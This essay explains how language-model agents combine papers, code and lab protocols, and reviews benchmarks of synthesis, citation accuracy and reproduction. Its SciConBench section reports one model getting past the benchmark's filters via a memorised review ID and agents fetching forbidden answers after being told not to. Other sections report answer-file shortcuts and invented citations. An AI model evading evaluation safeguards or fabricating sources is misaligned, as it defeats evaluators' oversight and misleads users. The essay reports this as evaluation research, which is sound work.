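# How language models combine research papers, code and laboratory protocols over long chains of reasoning

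## What it means to combine papers, code and protocols

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce more text, including code. Scientists use language models to search and read research papers, write and run analysis programs, and plan laboratory work. These jobs overlap because the record of a single experiment is usually spread across several places. Researchers describe their result in a paper. The code that turned their raw measurements into that result is stored separately, often in an online repository. The protocol, which is the written procedure for the experiment, including its materials, ordered steps and conditions, may be in a supplement or in the laboratory's own files. Anyone checking whether the result holds up may need all three.

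Working out what they imply together is synthesis: drawing a conclusion from several sources that no single one of them states or establishes.

### Synthesis, retrieval, summary and recall

In medicine, "synthesis" has a settled meaning. *Summarizing study characteristics and preparing for synthesis* (McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical evidence, defines it as bringing together data from a set of studies "with the aim of drawing conclusions about a body of evidence". Before synthesis, reviewers summarise each study by tabulating who took part, what treatment they received and what the researchers measured, and then decide which studies are alike enough to compare. McKenzie and colleagues point out that these steps can take many subjective decisions, and that published reviews rarely describe them.

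Retrieval and summary are easy to mistake for synthesis because a language model's prose is equally smooth in all three. Retrieval is finding a passage, as when someone asks which measurements a script leaves out and the model locates the line. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe as drawing on outside sources, such as web search results or a company database, while the model produces its answer. Summary is shortening one source. Language models do this well, but according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), scientific synthesis takes "more than fluent compression". It requires identifying the main claims, determining what supports each one, and explaining how the papers relate to one another.

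Recall, meaning the repetition of training data, is harder to spot from outside. If the training text included a famous paper and the arguments about it, a model can reproduce the critics' conclusion without using any of the documents it was given. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether models can find mismatches between papers and code, and it includes a check for recall in which models get only the code. A model that still finds a mismatch must have relied on the code and its comments, or on what it absorbed about the paper in training.

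Recall is less of a worry when nobody has written the conclusion down. *SciNets* (2026) describes a system that looks for such conclusions by tracing chains of mechanism across papers that do not cite each other. But a correct synthesis can still have little value. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues had experts score AI-written syntheses of 102 articles. The experts found them largely accurate but got little insight from them.

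### What each kind of material can establish

A paper establishes what its authors claim and how they describe getting there. It does not establish that their computer did what they describe.

Code is better evidence of the analysis because it shows which measurements went into an average, which formula the analysts used and what they left out. Somebody still has to run it on the original data to confirm that this version produced the published numbers. Code also contains no information about what happened at the bench, except any labels the experimenters attached to their data.

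The protocol describes the physical steps of an experiment, including which cells went where, for how long and at what temperature. It records what people planned to do, so a careful reader would also want the laboratory's notes on any departures from it. Even so, it is closer than the paper or the code to what people physically did.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych sort the conflicts between a paper and its code into three types. In a "difference", the code follows different logic from what the paper describes. In a "paper omission", the paper leaves out an important step that the code contains. In a "code omission", the code lacks a step that the paper describes. They exclude ordinary bugs, as well as default settings that a user can change to match the paper. Their scheme does not cover protocols, although whether an omission is harmless often depends on the protocol.

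### An invented example

In an invented experiment, biologists report in a paper that cells treated with a drug grew 20% more than untreated control cells. They grew the treated cells in 12 wells (small cups in a plastic laboratory plate) and measured growth on a scale where the controls average 100.

Their analysis script drops 4 of the 12 treated wells before averaging. The 8 wells it keeps average 120, which gives the 20% gain, while the 4 it drops average 75. With all 12 wells included, the treated average is (8 × 120 + 4 × 75) / 12 = 105, and the gain falls to 5%.

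Someone with only the paper has no reason to doubt the 20%. Opening the script as well will probably make them suspect cherry-picking, because the biologists dropped their lowest values and the effect quadrupled. But the protocol's plate map shows that all four dropped wells were at the edge of the plate, where evaporation slows growth. That is a reasonable basis for dropping them, but it applies equally to control cells, so dropping the treated edge wells is fair only if the biologists dropped the control edge wells too.

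The fair figure depends on which wells the control average of 100 includes. If the script also dropped the controls' edge wells, 20% is the fair figure because it compares inner wells with inner wells, while 5% is misleadingly low because it compares treated wells from all over the plate with controls from the middle. If the script kept the controls' edge wells, the average of 100 could come from 12 control wells, with 8 inner ones averaging 112 and 4 edge ones averaging 76. Comparing only inner wells would then give 120 against 112, a gain of about 7%, which would mean that most of the reported effect came from where the wells sat.

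The paper contains the claim being checked, the plate map shows which control wells were at the edge, and the script shows whether those wells went into the control average. A reader has to infer from all three whether the claim holds, because the answer isn't written in any of them.

Published measurements also show that the edge effect is real. Mansoury, Hamed and colleagues (2021), in *The edge effect*, grew colorectal cancer cells for 72 hours in two brands of 96-well plate. The outer wells showed 35% less metabolic activity than the central ones in one brand and 16% less in the other. The invented edge wells are 37.5% below the inner ones (75 against 120), which would be about right for the worse brand but suspiciously large for the better one. In the worse brand, the second row in also showed 25% less activity, so leaving out only the outermost wells would not have removed the effect.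 Leaving out outer wells is common practice, and the experimenters following the cell-toxicity protocol in *Collaborative study of thresholds for mutagens* do it evenly, leaving all 36 outer wells of the plate unused and working with the other 60.

A model that reaches a verdict on such a case should also record what the verdict is based on. *ScholarStack* (2026) stores research findings so that AI tools can reuse them. Each synthesis in it has three parts: an account (the interpretation), a scope (the conditions and studies it covers) and a basis (the facts it cites, each marked as supporting, opposing or limiting). For the invented experiment, the script's exclusion would oppose the 20% claim, the plate map would limit that objection, and the scope would be one plate.

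### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often fragments of words, and repeatedly produces the next one. Many current models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Bengio and colleagues call this chain of thought, and note that breaking a complex task into smaller steps can make the answer more accurate. A chain of reasoning is any series of steps in which later ones depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake can make later steps wrong.

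A model by itself cannot open a file or run a script. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Given the cell experiment, an agent might list the files, open the script, notice the line that drops four wells, rerun the analysis without it, get 105, and look for the plate map. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents in nearly the same way, as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Some definitions require more independence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition.

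The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, files, instructions and checks. *SIA* (2026) lists the parts of a simple agent's harness: a fixed text that frames the task, code that carries out the model's tool requests, code that extracts the final answer, and any other fixed supporting code.

The harness shapes what an agent does, so a test measures the model and harness together, and its result can go out of date when either changes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a case from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so engineers built periodic resets into the harness. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't do this, which made the resets useless.

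### Where a model can hold information

Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights hold general knowledge, such as the fact that wells at the edge of a plate lose water faster. They do not normally change while an agent works, and knowledge drawn from them comes without a reliable record of its source.

The context window is the text a model can read at one time. Everything specific to the task, including the script and the plate map, has to pass through it. In Baumgärtner and Gurevych's collection of papers and codebases, the median paper was 14,200 tokens long, and the median paper with its code was 56,903. In 73 of 276 cases, the paper and code together exceeded 100,000 tokens.

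Long inputs can be difficult for a model even when they fit in its context window. A transformer, the usual design, relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens. The median paper with code is four times as long as the median paper alone, so it has sixteen times as many pairs. Anthropic reports that models gradually become less accurate at recalling what is in the window as it fills, though the degree varies between models. A model could miss, for example, a line that drops four wells somewhere in forty thousand tokens of code.

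Information can also be stored in external files: the original documents, notes the agent writes for itself, or a log of everything it has done. These files can be far larger than the window, but they affect the model's output only when the harness or the agent loads them back in.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent's lasting configuration as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. It uses X for the temporary context of the current interaction. All three determine what the agent does. The model is stateless, which means it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to put back into the context anything the agent seems to remember about the task.

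The choice of what to put back therefore matters. When a window is nearly full, a harness may have the model summarise the work so far and start again from the summary, which engineers call compaction. Suppose this happens after the agent has read the cell script but before it has opened the plate map, and the summary reads "script compares mean growth of treated and control wells". That is accurate but omits the exclusion. The agent can recover it only by going back to the file or a stored log, and it may have no reason to look. Anthropic warns that it is hard to know in advance which tokens later steps will need.

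### Tasks with a verifier and tasks that need judgement

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a model's output is correct without relying on the model's own assessment. One example is a test suite, a set of small programs that run code and compare its results with known answers. Another is a proof checker, which checks every step of a formal mathematical proof.

Checks on a model's work need to be independent of the model. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models by having them write test suites from a specification, then running the suites against a correct program written by a human. The correct program passed only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, but its suites caught only 13% of the wrong programs, a figure based on only seven code repositories.

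*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, is verifiable, and experts reliably agree on it. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ on them. One of the paper's examples is deciding what a piece of research implies, which is a large part of synthesis. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about those where human judgement is systematically flawed.

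The distinction also affects what models become good at. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, for example, while a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test. The tasks best suited to training have an objectively right answer and a check that is fast, works on many solutions at once, contains little noise and can rank one solution above another. Developers use this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which refines a model by rewarding outputs that pass an objective check. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes this as the standard explanation for why recent models such as Fable manage impressive feats of engineering but seem to struggle with novel research from start to finish.

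Neither automated tests nor human review is safe to use alone. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 code changes by AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. That estimate adjusts for inconsistent reviewing, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports the opposite failure in changes by AI agents that were meant to make software faster. Of 30 that human maintainers had accepted, 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse, which timing the software would have shown.

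"Hard to verify" also covers several kinds of task. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual split between easy and hard to verify tasks to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. In a reply, one reader singles out tasks that are hard to verify only because checking them takes a lot of resources, and expects AI to take over these tasks much sooner than the rest.

The cell experiment raises questions that range from easily checked to matters of judgement. A short program can recompute the 105, look up each dropped well on the plate map, and check whether the script treated the control wells in the same way. It takes more work to find out whether the edge effect in this laboratory's plates is big enough to explain a drop from 120 to 75, but the biologists could fill a plate with untreated cells, wait three days and measure. If the result is a 7% gain on a single plate, and the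 biologists may have chosen their exclusion rule after seeing the data, then how much to believe in the drug is a matter of judgement that a test suite can't settle.

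## Weighing a body of research papers

One plate of cells would not settle whether the drug works. Other laboratories may have tested it with different cells, doses and methods, and someone has to decide what their papers show together. Medicine has a well-developed procedure for this, called a systematic review. A team defines a question, searches for every relevant study, judges how reliable each one is, and writes a conclusion. According to *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), a Cochrane review can take more than two years.

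Several companies now offer "deep research" agents that attempt something similar in a single session. They search the web repeatedly, read what they find and write a long report with citations.

### Finding the right papers

Suppose a doctor asks an agent whether balance classes prevent falls. Reviewers would first split this question into a population (such as people over 65 living at home), an intervention (a weekly class), a comparison (no class) and an outcome (the number of falls in a year). The agent can then use these parts to write several searches, including synonyms that researchers may have used.

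Next the model has to rank the results. Some search tools match keywords, while others turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both methods mostly measure whether a paper is on the right topic, so a small study without a control group can rank above a large trial.

Agents also search badly. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often guess an answer from what they learned in training and then search for confirmation. Some give up after a few failed attempts and conclude that the paper doesn't exist. Others keep searching without success and eventually invent details to make a partial match fit.

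A highly ranked paper may also have been retracted. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to judge the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise discredited papers, 30 times each. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. An agent with web access could look up each paper's status, so this failure should be one of the easier ones to fix, provided that the harness requires the agent to check.

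### Extracting and comparing claims

The agent has to extract each paper's claim together with its conditions. For example, one trial of balance classes might find fewer falls among people in their seventies living at home, while another finds no difference among nursing-home residents in their nineties. Both findings can be true, but if the agent drops the conditions, it is left with two contradictory claims, that balance classes prevent falls and that they don't.

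Models often drop the qualifications that limit a paper's findings. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts. In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, the model summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing an overly broad claim. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although all the models tested are now at least a year and a half old.

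Jung and colleagues found the same fault in conclusions drawn from many papers. Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro wrote that programmes for young children with obesity reduce body mass index and consistently improve activity, diet and knowledge. The Cochrane review on the same question concluded that such programmes may slightly improve quality of life.

The agent also has to compare study designs. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to the balance class at random, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. In an observational study, people choose whether to attend, and those who sign up may already have been steadier on their feet. Cochrane reviewers consider such risks, along with small samples and short follow-up, when they rate the certainty of the evidence. Models both overrate and underrate this certainty. Gemini 3 Pro cited "high-quality evidence" that the DASH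 diet, which is meant to lower blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease. Cochrane reviewers had rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low and called the effect on major outcomes such as heart attacks inconclusive.

When studies still disagree, a reviewer can check whether they measured the same thing in the same kind of people, give more weight to the better-designed ones, or report that the question is open. Agents sometimes reach the wrong conclusion. When asked about surgery for bleeding in the brain, OpenAI's o3-deep-research wrote that large trials and pooled analyses had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery may improve both. The difference may partly be one of scope, because the agent described early open surgery and the reviewers considered any surgery to remove the clot. But a doctor who asked the general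 question would still have received the wrong answer.

Most errors seem to occur after the search, when models synthesize what they found. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of models at work and found synthesis errors in 18 and errors in finding or choosing sources in 6. Models turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, sometimes after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. They also reported precise effect sizes that were in none of their sources.

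Another benchmark, MedEvidence, gives models the studies that Cochrane's reviewers used, so they don't have to search for them. According to Paper Notes' summary of *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, it has 284 questions from 100 reviews. Among 25 models, those built to reason at length were not necessarily better, and increasing model size helped less as models got larger.

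### PaperQA2, OpenScholar and later systems

PaperQA2 was an early attempt to automate the procedure. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues described it in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024). The agent could search for papers, follow their citations, summarise the passages relevant to a question and search again before answering.

The system also looked for contradictions by extracting claims from biology papers and checking each one against the rest of the literature. It reported an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, and human experts agreed with 70% of them. That was impressive for 2024, but the figure doesn't measure how many contradictions the system missed.

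OpenScholar, which Asai, He and colleagues released later in 2024, searched its own store of 45 million open-access papers. Its main addition was a feedback loop in which the model criticised its draft, looked for missing evidence and rewrote the answer. In the team's tests, GPT-4o without such a store invented 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

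Later developers trained agents on the search process itself. In *SciLENS*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works offline with about 12 million paper records. It can follow chains of citations and draw charts of trends, and the charts take up less of the context window than text. In training, they rewarded early planning and claims grounded in evidence, as well as correct answers. They report that the agent had the best citation accuracy of the systems they compared on four established tests. However, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored the answers, and it is also the model they trained to make the agent, so it may favour writing like its own.

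### SciConBench

Jung and colleagues built SciConBench to test whether agents can reach the same conclusions as experts. A language model turns each Cochrane review's stated objectives into a question, and the review's conclusions serve as the reference answer. The collection had 9,107 questions in January 2026 and 9,214 by October. The main experiment used the 268 reviews published after every tested model's training cutoff, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

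The answers are still on the web, where an agent could look them up, so the researchers built what they call a clean room. Their harness, SciConHarness, filters everything the agent's search and browsing tools return. It removes search results from Cochrane's websites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's name in the title, and anything published after the review. It also blocks pages that contain the word "Cochrane" or the review's title.

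The researchers checked 150 tool outputs by hand and found that the filters had removed every copy of the target reviews, though some indirect traces, such as news coverage, got through. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the filters by using a review's identification number, which it had memorised, to request the article from a public database. The researchers then blocked that route. Earlier editions of a review can also get through under a different title.

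To score an answer, one model splits it into atomic facts, each a single piece of information. A second model labels each fact as supported by the Cochrane review, contradicted by it, or neither. Precision is the share of the answer's facts that the review supports. Recall is the share of the reference conclusion's facts that the answer covers. Factual F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low unless both are reasonably high.

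Suppose an answer makes 8 claims, and the 3 correct ones cover 3 of the 5 facts in the reference. Precision is 3/8 = 0.375 and recall is 3/5 = 0.6. F1 is (2 × 0.375 × 0.6) / (0.375 + 0.6), or about 0.46.

That holds if the review doesn't address the other five claims. SciConBench also multiplies precision by one minus the share of claims the review contradicts. If it contradicts one of the eight, precision falls to 0.375 × 7/8 = 0.328 and F1 to about 0.42. If it contradicts all five, F1 falls to about 0.23.

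The best clean-room score in the original experiment was 0.337, by o3-deep-research, a 2025 system that scored 0.508 without the filters. Every system scored lower in the clean room, by 0.020 to 0.172. The researchers saw agents fetch the Cochrane conclusion even after being told not to use it.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well from general medical knowledge as they did after searching for and reading the underlying studies. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 without tools and 0.300 with clean-room search, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.291 to 0.297.

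In the clean room, Cochrane's reviews supported 45% of the facts from o3-deep-research, contradicted 6% and neither supported nor contradicted 49%. Some of that last group may be true statements that the reviewers had no reason to include, so a score of 0.337 doesn't mean that two thirds of an answer is false. The contradictions are more worrying. At about 30 facts per answer, 6% is roughly two contradictions per answer, and 73% of the answers had at least one.

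The labels are also somewhat noisy. Two doctors agreed on only 69% of the precision labels and 83% of the recall labels, and the scoring model agreed with them about as often. The Cochrane reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95 when submitted as answers. This shows that the scoring works, but the score isn't a human baseline, because a second team of experts would probably choose and word its facts differently.

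SciConBench's live dashboard adds new reviews each month and tests the latest models from seven laboratories. In the September 2026 release, which covered 185 reviews published since July 2025, GPT-6.1 Sol led with an F1 of 0.411, and the other six models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall of the reference facts (0.481) but the lowest precision (0.264), for an F1 of 0.312. The rise from 0.337 to 0.411 suggests progress, though the two scores come from different sets of reviews, and newer models may have seen some of the older reviews in training.

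Tools that people already use have similar problems. Jung and colleagues put the original 268 questions, without any filters, to Google AI Overview, Google AI Mode and OpenEvidence, a service for doctors. OpenEvidence scored highest, at 0.522, and the two Google products scored 0.384 and 0.361. At least half of each tool's answers contradicted the Cochrane review on at least one point, even though the tools could retrieve the review.

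### Building a comparison table

Reviewers often lay out their evidence as a table, with a row for each study or method and a column for each property. Tang and colleagues included building such a table as the last of four kinds of task in SciExplore, which has 103 tasks written by experts. They tested models and agents from late 2025 and earlier.

In the first kind, an agent follows a chain of clues through scientific databases such as PubChem to a specific entry. In the second, it identifies a paper from a deliberately vague description. In the third, it works out which paper belongs at each gap in a paragraph whose citations the experts have removed. In the fourth, it gathers evidence from many papers into a table with fixed columns.

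| Task | Number of tasks | Best score | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a database entry | 39 | 44% | Tongyi DeepResearch |
| Identify a vaguely described paper | 32 | 56% | Gemini Deep Research |
| Restore missing references | 14 | 60% | OpenAI Deep Research |
| Build a comparison table | 18 | 30% of cells, 19% of whole rows | OpenAI Deep Research |

OpenAI's agent scored 60% on restoring references and 23% on finding database entries, so scores don't fall steadily from the first task to the last. But almost every system did badly on the tables.

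One reason is that errors multiply. If an agent finds half of the papers it needs and reads each cell correctly 90% of the time, it gets 45% of the cells right, but only about 30% of five-cell rows completely right (0.5 × 0.9⁵).

The best agent retrieved only about 30% of the entries that should have had a row in the table, and careful reading can't fill in a row for a paper the agent never found. Tang and colleagues blame overly narrow searches. Unlike an agent looking for one paper, an agent building a table has to keep searching until it has found every paper that belongs in it.

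Errors in formatting and reading reduce accuracy further. Gemini Deep Research found nearly the same number of required entries as OpenAI's agent, but filled in only 16% of the cells correctly, compared with 30% for OpenAI's agent. It followed the required table format in 56% of tasks, while OpenAI's agent did so in 89%, and it tended to write a report instead. Agents also relied on abstracts and missed details in the body of a paper, including ones that corrected the abstract.

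### Writing the report and attaching citations

After gathering evidence, the agent has to write a report in which each citation supports the sentence it follows. Many deep research systems divide this work among agents. One summarises web pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final text.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind. They checked sentences from each agent against the material the agent had received, and counted a sentence as a mistake if the material didn't support it or if it lacked the right citations.

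In a system called MS-Agent, agents that summarised a single document had an error rate of 0.9%. The agent that turned researchers' notes into chapters made mistakes in 62% of its sentences, even though it ran on a stronger model (GPT-5 mini rather than GPT-5 nano). This suggests combining sources is harder than summarising one.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. After Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it raw extracts instead of other agents' notes, the share of claims with proper support rose by 5 percentage points. These figures depend on a model judge, which agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

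### Invented citations

Language models can also cite papers that don't exist, as early chatbots often did. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18%.

Models still often invent references when they work from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took passages from 69 biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models without web search to supply it. The share of invented references ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%.

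Claude Opus 4.8 did best partly because it declined to answer 52% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21% of its references. The test may be harder than ordinary use, since 50 of the 69 passages were published with an invented reference, so there was no original paper to find.

References to existing papers also contained errors. The journal was right 97% of the time, but the list of authors was right only 52% of the time. Models typically got the first author right and made up the rest. No model produced a fully correct reference in more than 54.6% of its responses.

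Newer models may produce more invented references because they cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen without internet access. The 2026 versions gave more false references per response than the 2025 versions, even where the proportion of false ones had not risen. The suggested explanation is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing sources, and the models continue to cite when they don't have those tools. This is conjecture, but it would fit the pattern across the three model families.

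Web access helps but doesn't remove the problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by search-equipped models from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses, depending on the model, were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Software can easily catch this kind of error. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, dead links fell to under 1% of those cited.

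### Real citations that do not support the claim

A link checker can't detect whether a cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in reports by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

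As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searches, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have too many sources to keep apart.

Their method probably exaggerates the problem. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the writer may not have meant it to cover. It also checks each claim against one source at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines two papers could fail against both because neither contains the whole claim. Synthesis is supposed to produce such sentences. If models that read more sources combine more of them, this could also explain part of the decline with more searching, but it seems unlikely to explain a fall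 to 17%.

### Whether readers notice

A reader who spot-checks a report will probably click a few links, see that they open pages on the right subject and move on. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, nearly all reports from leading models would have passed that check. Invented references can also look convincing, since most people would recognise a real first author and a plausible title.

Checking an answer properly is slow. The doctors who helped validate SciConBench needed about 6 minutes per fact, so an answer with 30 facts would take about three hours. Few people who use an agent to save time will spend that long checking its answer.

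Invented references get published even though authors, reviewers and editors all have a chance to catch them. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Topaz. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Practical Neurology reports that the audit could not determine the cause, which might include deliberate misconduct as well as careless use of AI. The audit also did not estimate how many invented references it had missed.

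None of these studies gave people a flawed report and counted how many errors they found, so the evidence about readers is indirect, but it suggests that they would miss many of the errors. A single search can show that a cited paper doesn't exist, but readers have to read the source to notice that a claim overstates it or leaves out a condition, such as that the finding applies only to people living at home.

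## Checking a paper against its code

Reading a cited paper in full shows whether a report has overstated it, but the reader still has to take the paper's own numbers on trust. When researchers release their code, an agent can check those numbers more directly.

Suppose a paper describes a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and is right 90% of the time. In the simplest check, the agent reruns the researchers' code on their X-rays and sees whether it gets about 90%. In a harder check, the agent rebuilds the program from the paper's description, without the code. In a third check, which is harder still, at least in principle, the agent doesn't get the paper either. It gets the X-rays and a way to score its answers, and tries to match or beat 90% by any method.

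To rerun code, an agent has to work out which of many scripts produced the number, which versions of other software the script needs, and which line of output matches the claim in the paper. Rebuilding a method takes closer reading, because the agent has to turn each sentence into instructions and notice missing details. An agent that picks its own method has no text to follow, so it has to understand the scientific problem. It still has a published number to aim for, which original research usually lacks.

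### What papers leave out

A program has to specify every step, while a paper usually describes only the decisions its authors thought important. Papers often omit details of preprocessing, the preparation of raw data for analysis, such as shrinking every X-ray to the same size or removing blurred ones. They may also omit the random seed, the number that determines a program's seemingly random choices. The pneumonia program might score 88% with one seed and 91% with another.

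A missing stopping rule can matter just as much. Training goes in rounds. If the last three score 86%, 90% and 87%, researchers who keep the best round will report 90%, while those who keep the last will report 87%. Picking the best round by its score on the test images would be a mistake, because those images are supposed to play no part in building the program.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, point out that an agent may discover a wrong guess only after hours of computing. Even then, it may be unclear whether the fault lies in the data, the model, the training settings or the machine. Simpler information can be missing too. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, estimated how much computing it would take to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine learning papers, and could take the figure directly from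 only 20 of them.

### Rerunning the code: CORE-Bench

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contains 270 tasks built from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. The papers come from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code packaged with its data and supporting software. Each paper became three tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. In the second, it gets a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for recreating the right software environment. In the hardest, it gets the code, the data and a README file of notes, and has to install everything itself.

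An agent must report specific results, such as a correlation shown in a plot, and passes only if it answers every question about a paper correctly. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand to see how much the results varied, and accepted answers within the expected range. They tested agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The best agent scored 60% at the easiest level and 21% at the hardest.

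Two years later, agents had nearly solved the hardest level. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 20 combinations of model, settings and harness on a corrected set of 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 got all of them right, and several agents running on GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4 missed only one. Agents also reached 100% on a separate set of 19 tasks that included physics, engineering and economics.

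The harness made a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the corrected tasks in CORE-Agent, the original benchmark's harness, and 95% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Yet Opus 4.6 got its perfect score in CORE-Agent. This makes older results hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 26.7% on the original hard tasks in CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues measured 84.6% for the same model in Codex, but on the corrected tasks.

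Strong agents also exposed faults in the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues found errors, such as wrong reference answers, in 15 of the 45 original hard tasks, and shortcuts in 20. Some shortcuts let an agent read the answer from a file left over from an earlier run, without running anything itself.

The near-perfect scores apply to papers that are unusually easy to reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for its bias towards projects that already work. Siegel and colleagues chose such projects deliberately, to test agents rather than papers, and left out code that took more than 45 minutes to run. They found that only 18 of 28 papers with code and data from a 2022 contest in reproducing machine learning research were completely reproducible.

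Agents do help with less tidy papers. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with GPT-5.4 and sometimes without any AI. Working without AI took about 2.1 times as long. In 19 of the 25 sessions with GPT-5.4, the agent did all the work apart from the initial setup. The experiment measured speed but did not check whether the answers were right.

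### Rebuilding the method: PaperBench

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) argue that publications, not code, communicate research. On that view, a competent reader should be able to get the result from the text. If nobody can, the paper probably leaves out something important.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The agent gets each paper and some clarifications from its authors, which make the task easier than working from the text alone. It may search the web but not look at the authors' code. It has to write its own code, run the experiments and leave a script that repeats them. The graders then run that script on a fresh machine, which helps them tell real results from ones the agent typed in by hand.

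Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric, which Starace and colleagues wrote with one of the paper's authors. The 20 trees end in 8,316 requirements that an agent either passes or fails. Some cover whether the code looks correct, others whether an experiment ran, and others whether its result matches the paper. Each requirement has a weight, and the score for a branch is the weighted average of the scores under it.

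A rubric for the pneumonia paper might give 75% of the weight to the main experiment and 25% to a comparison with an older program. Within the main experiment, correct code and a completed run might count for a quarter each, and a matching result for half. An agent that wrote the right code and ran it, but got the wrong result and skipped the comparison, would score half of 75%, or 37.5%, without reproducing any of the paper's findings.

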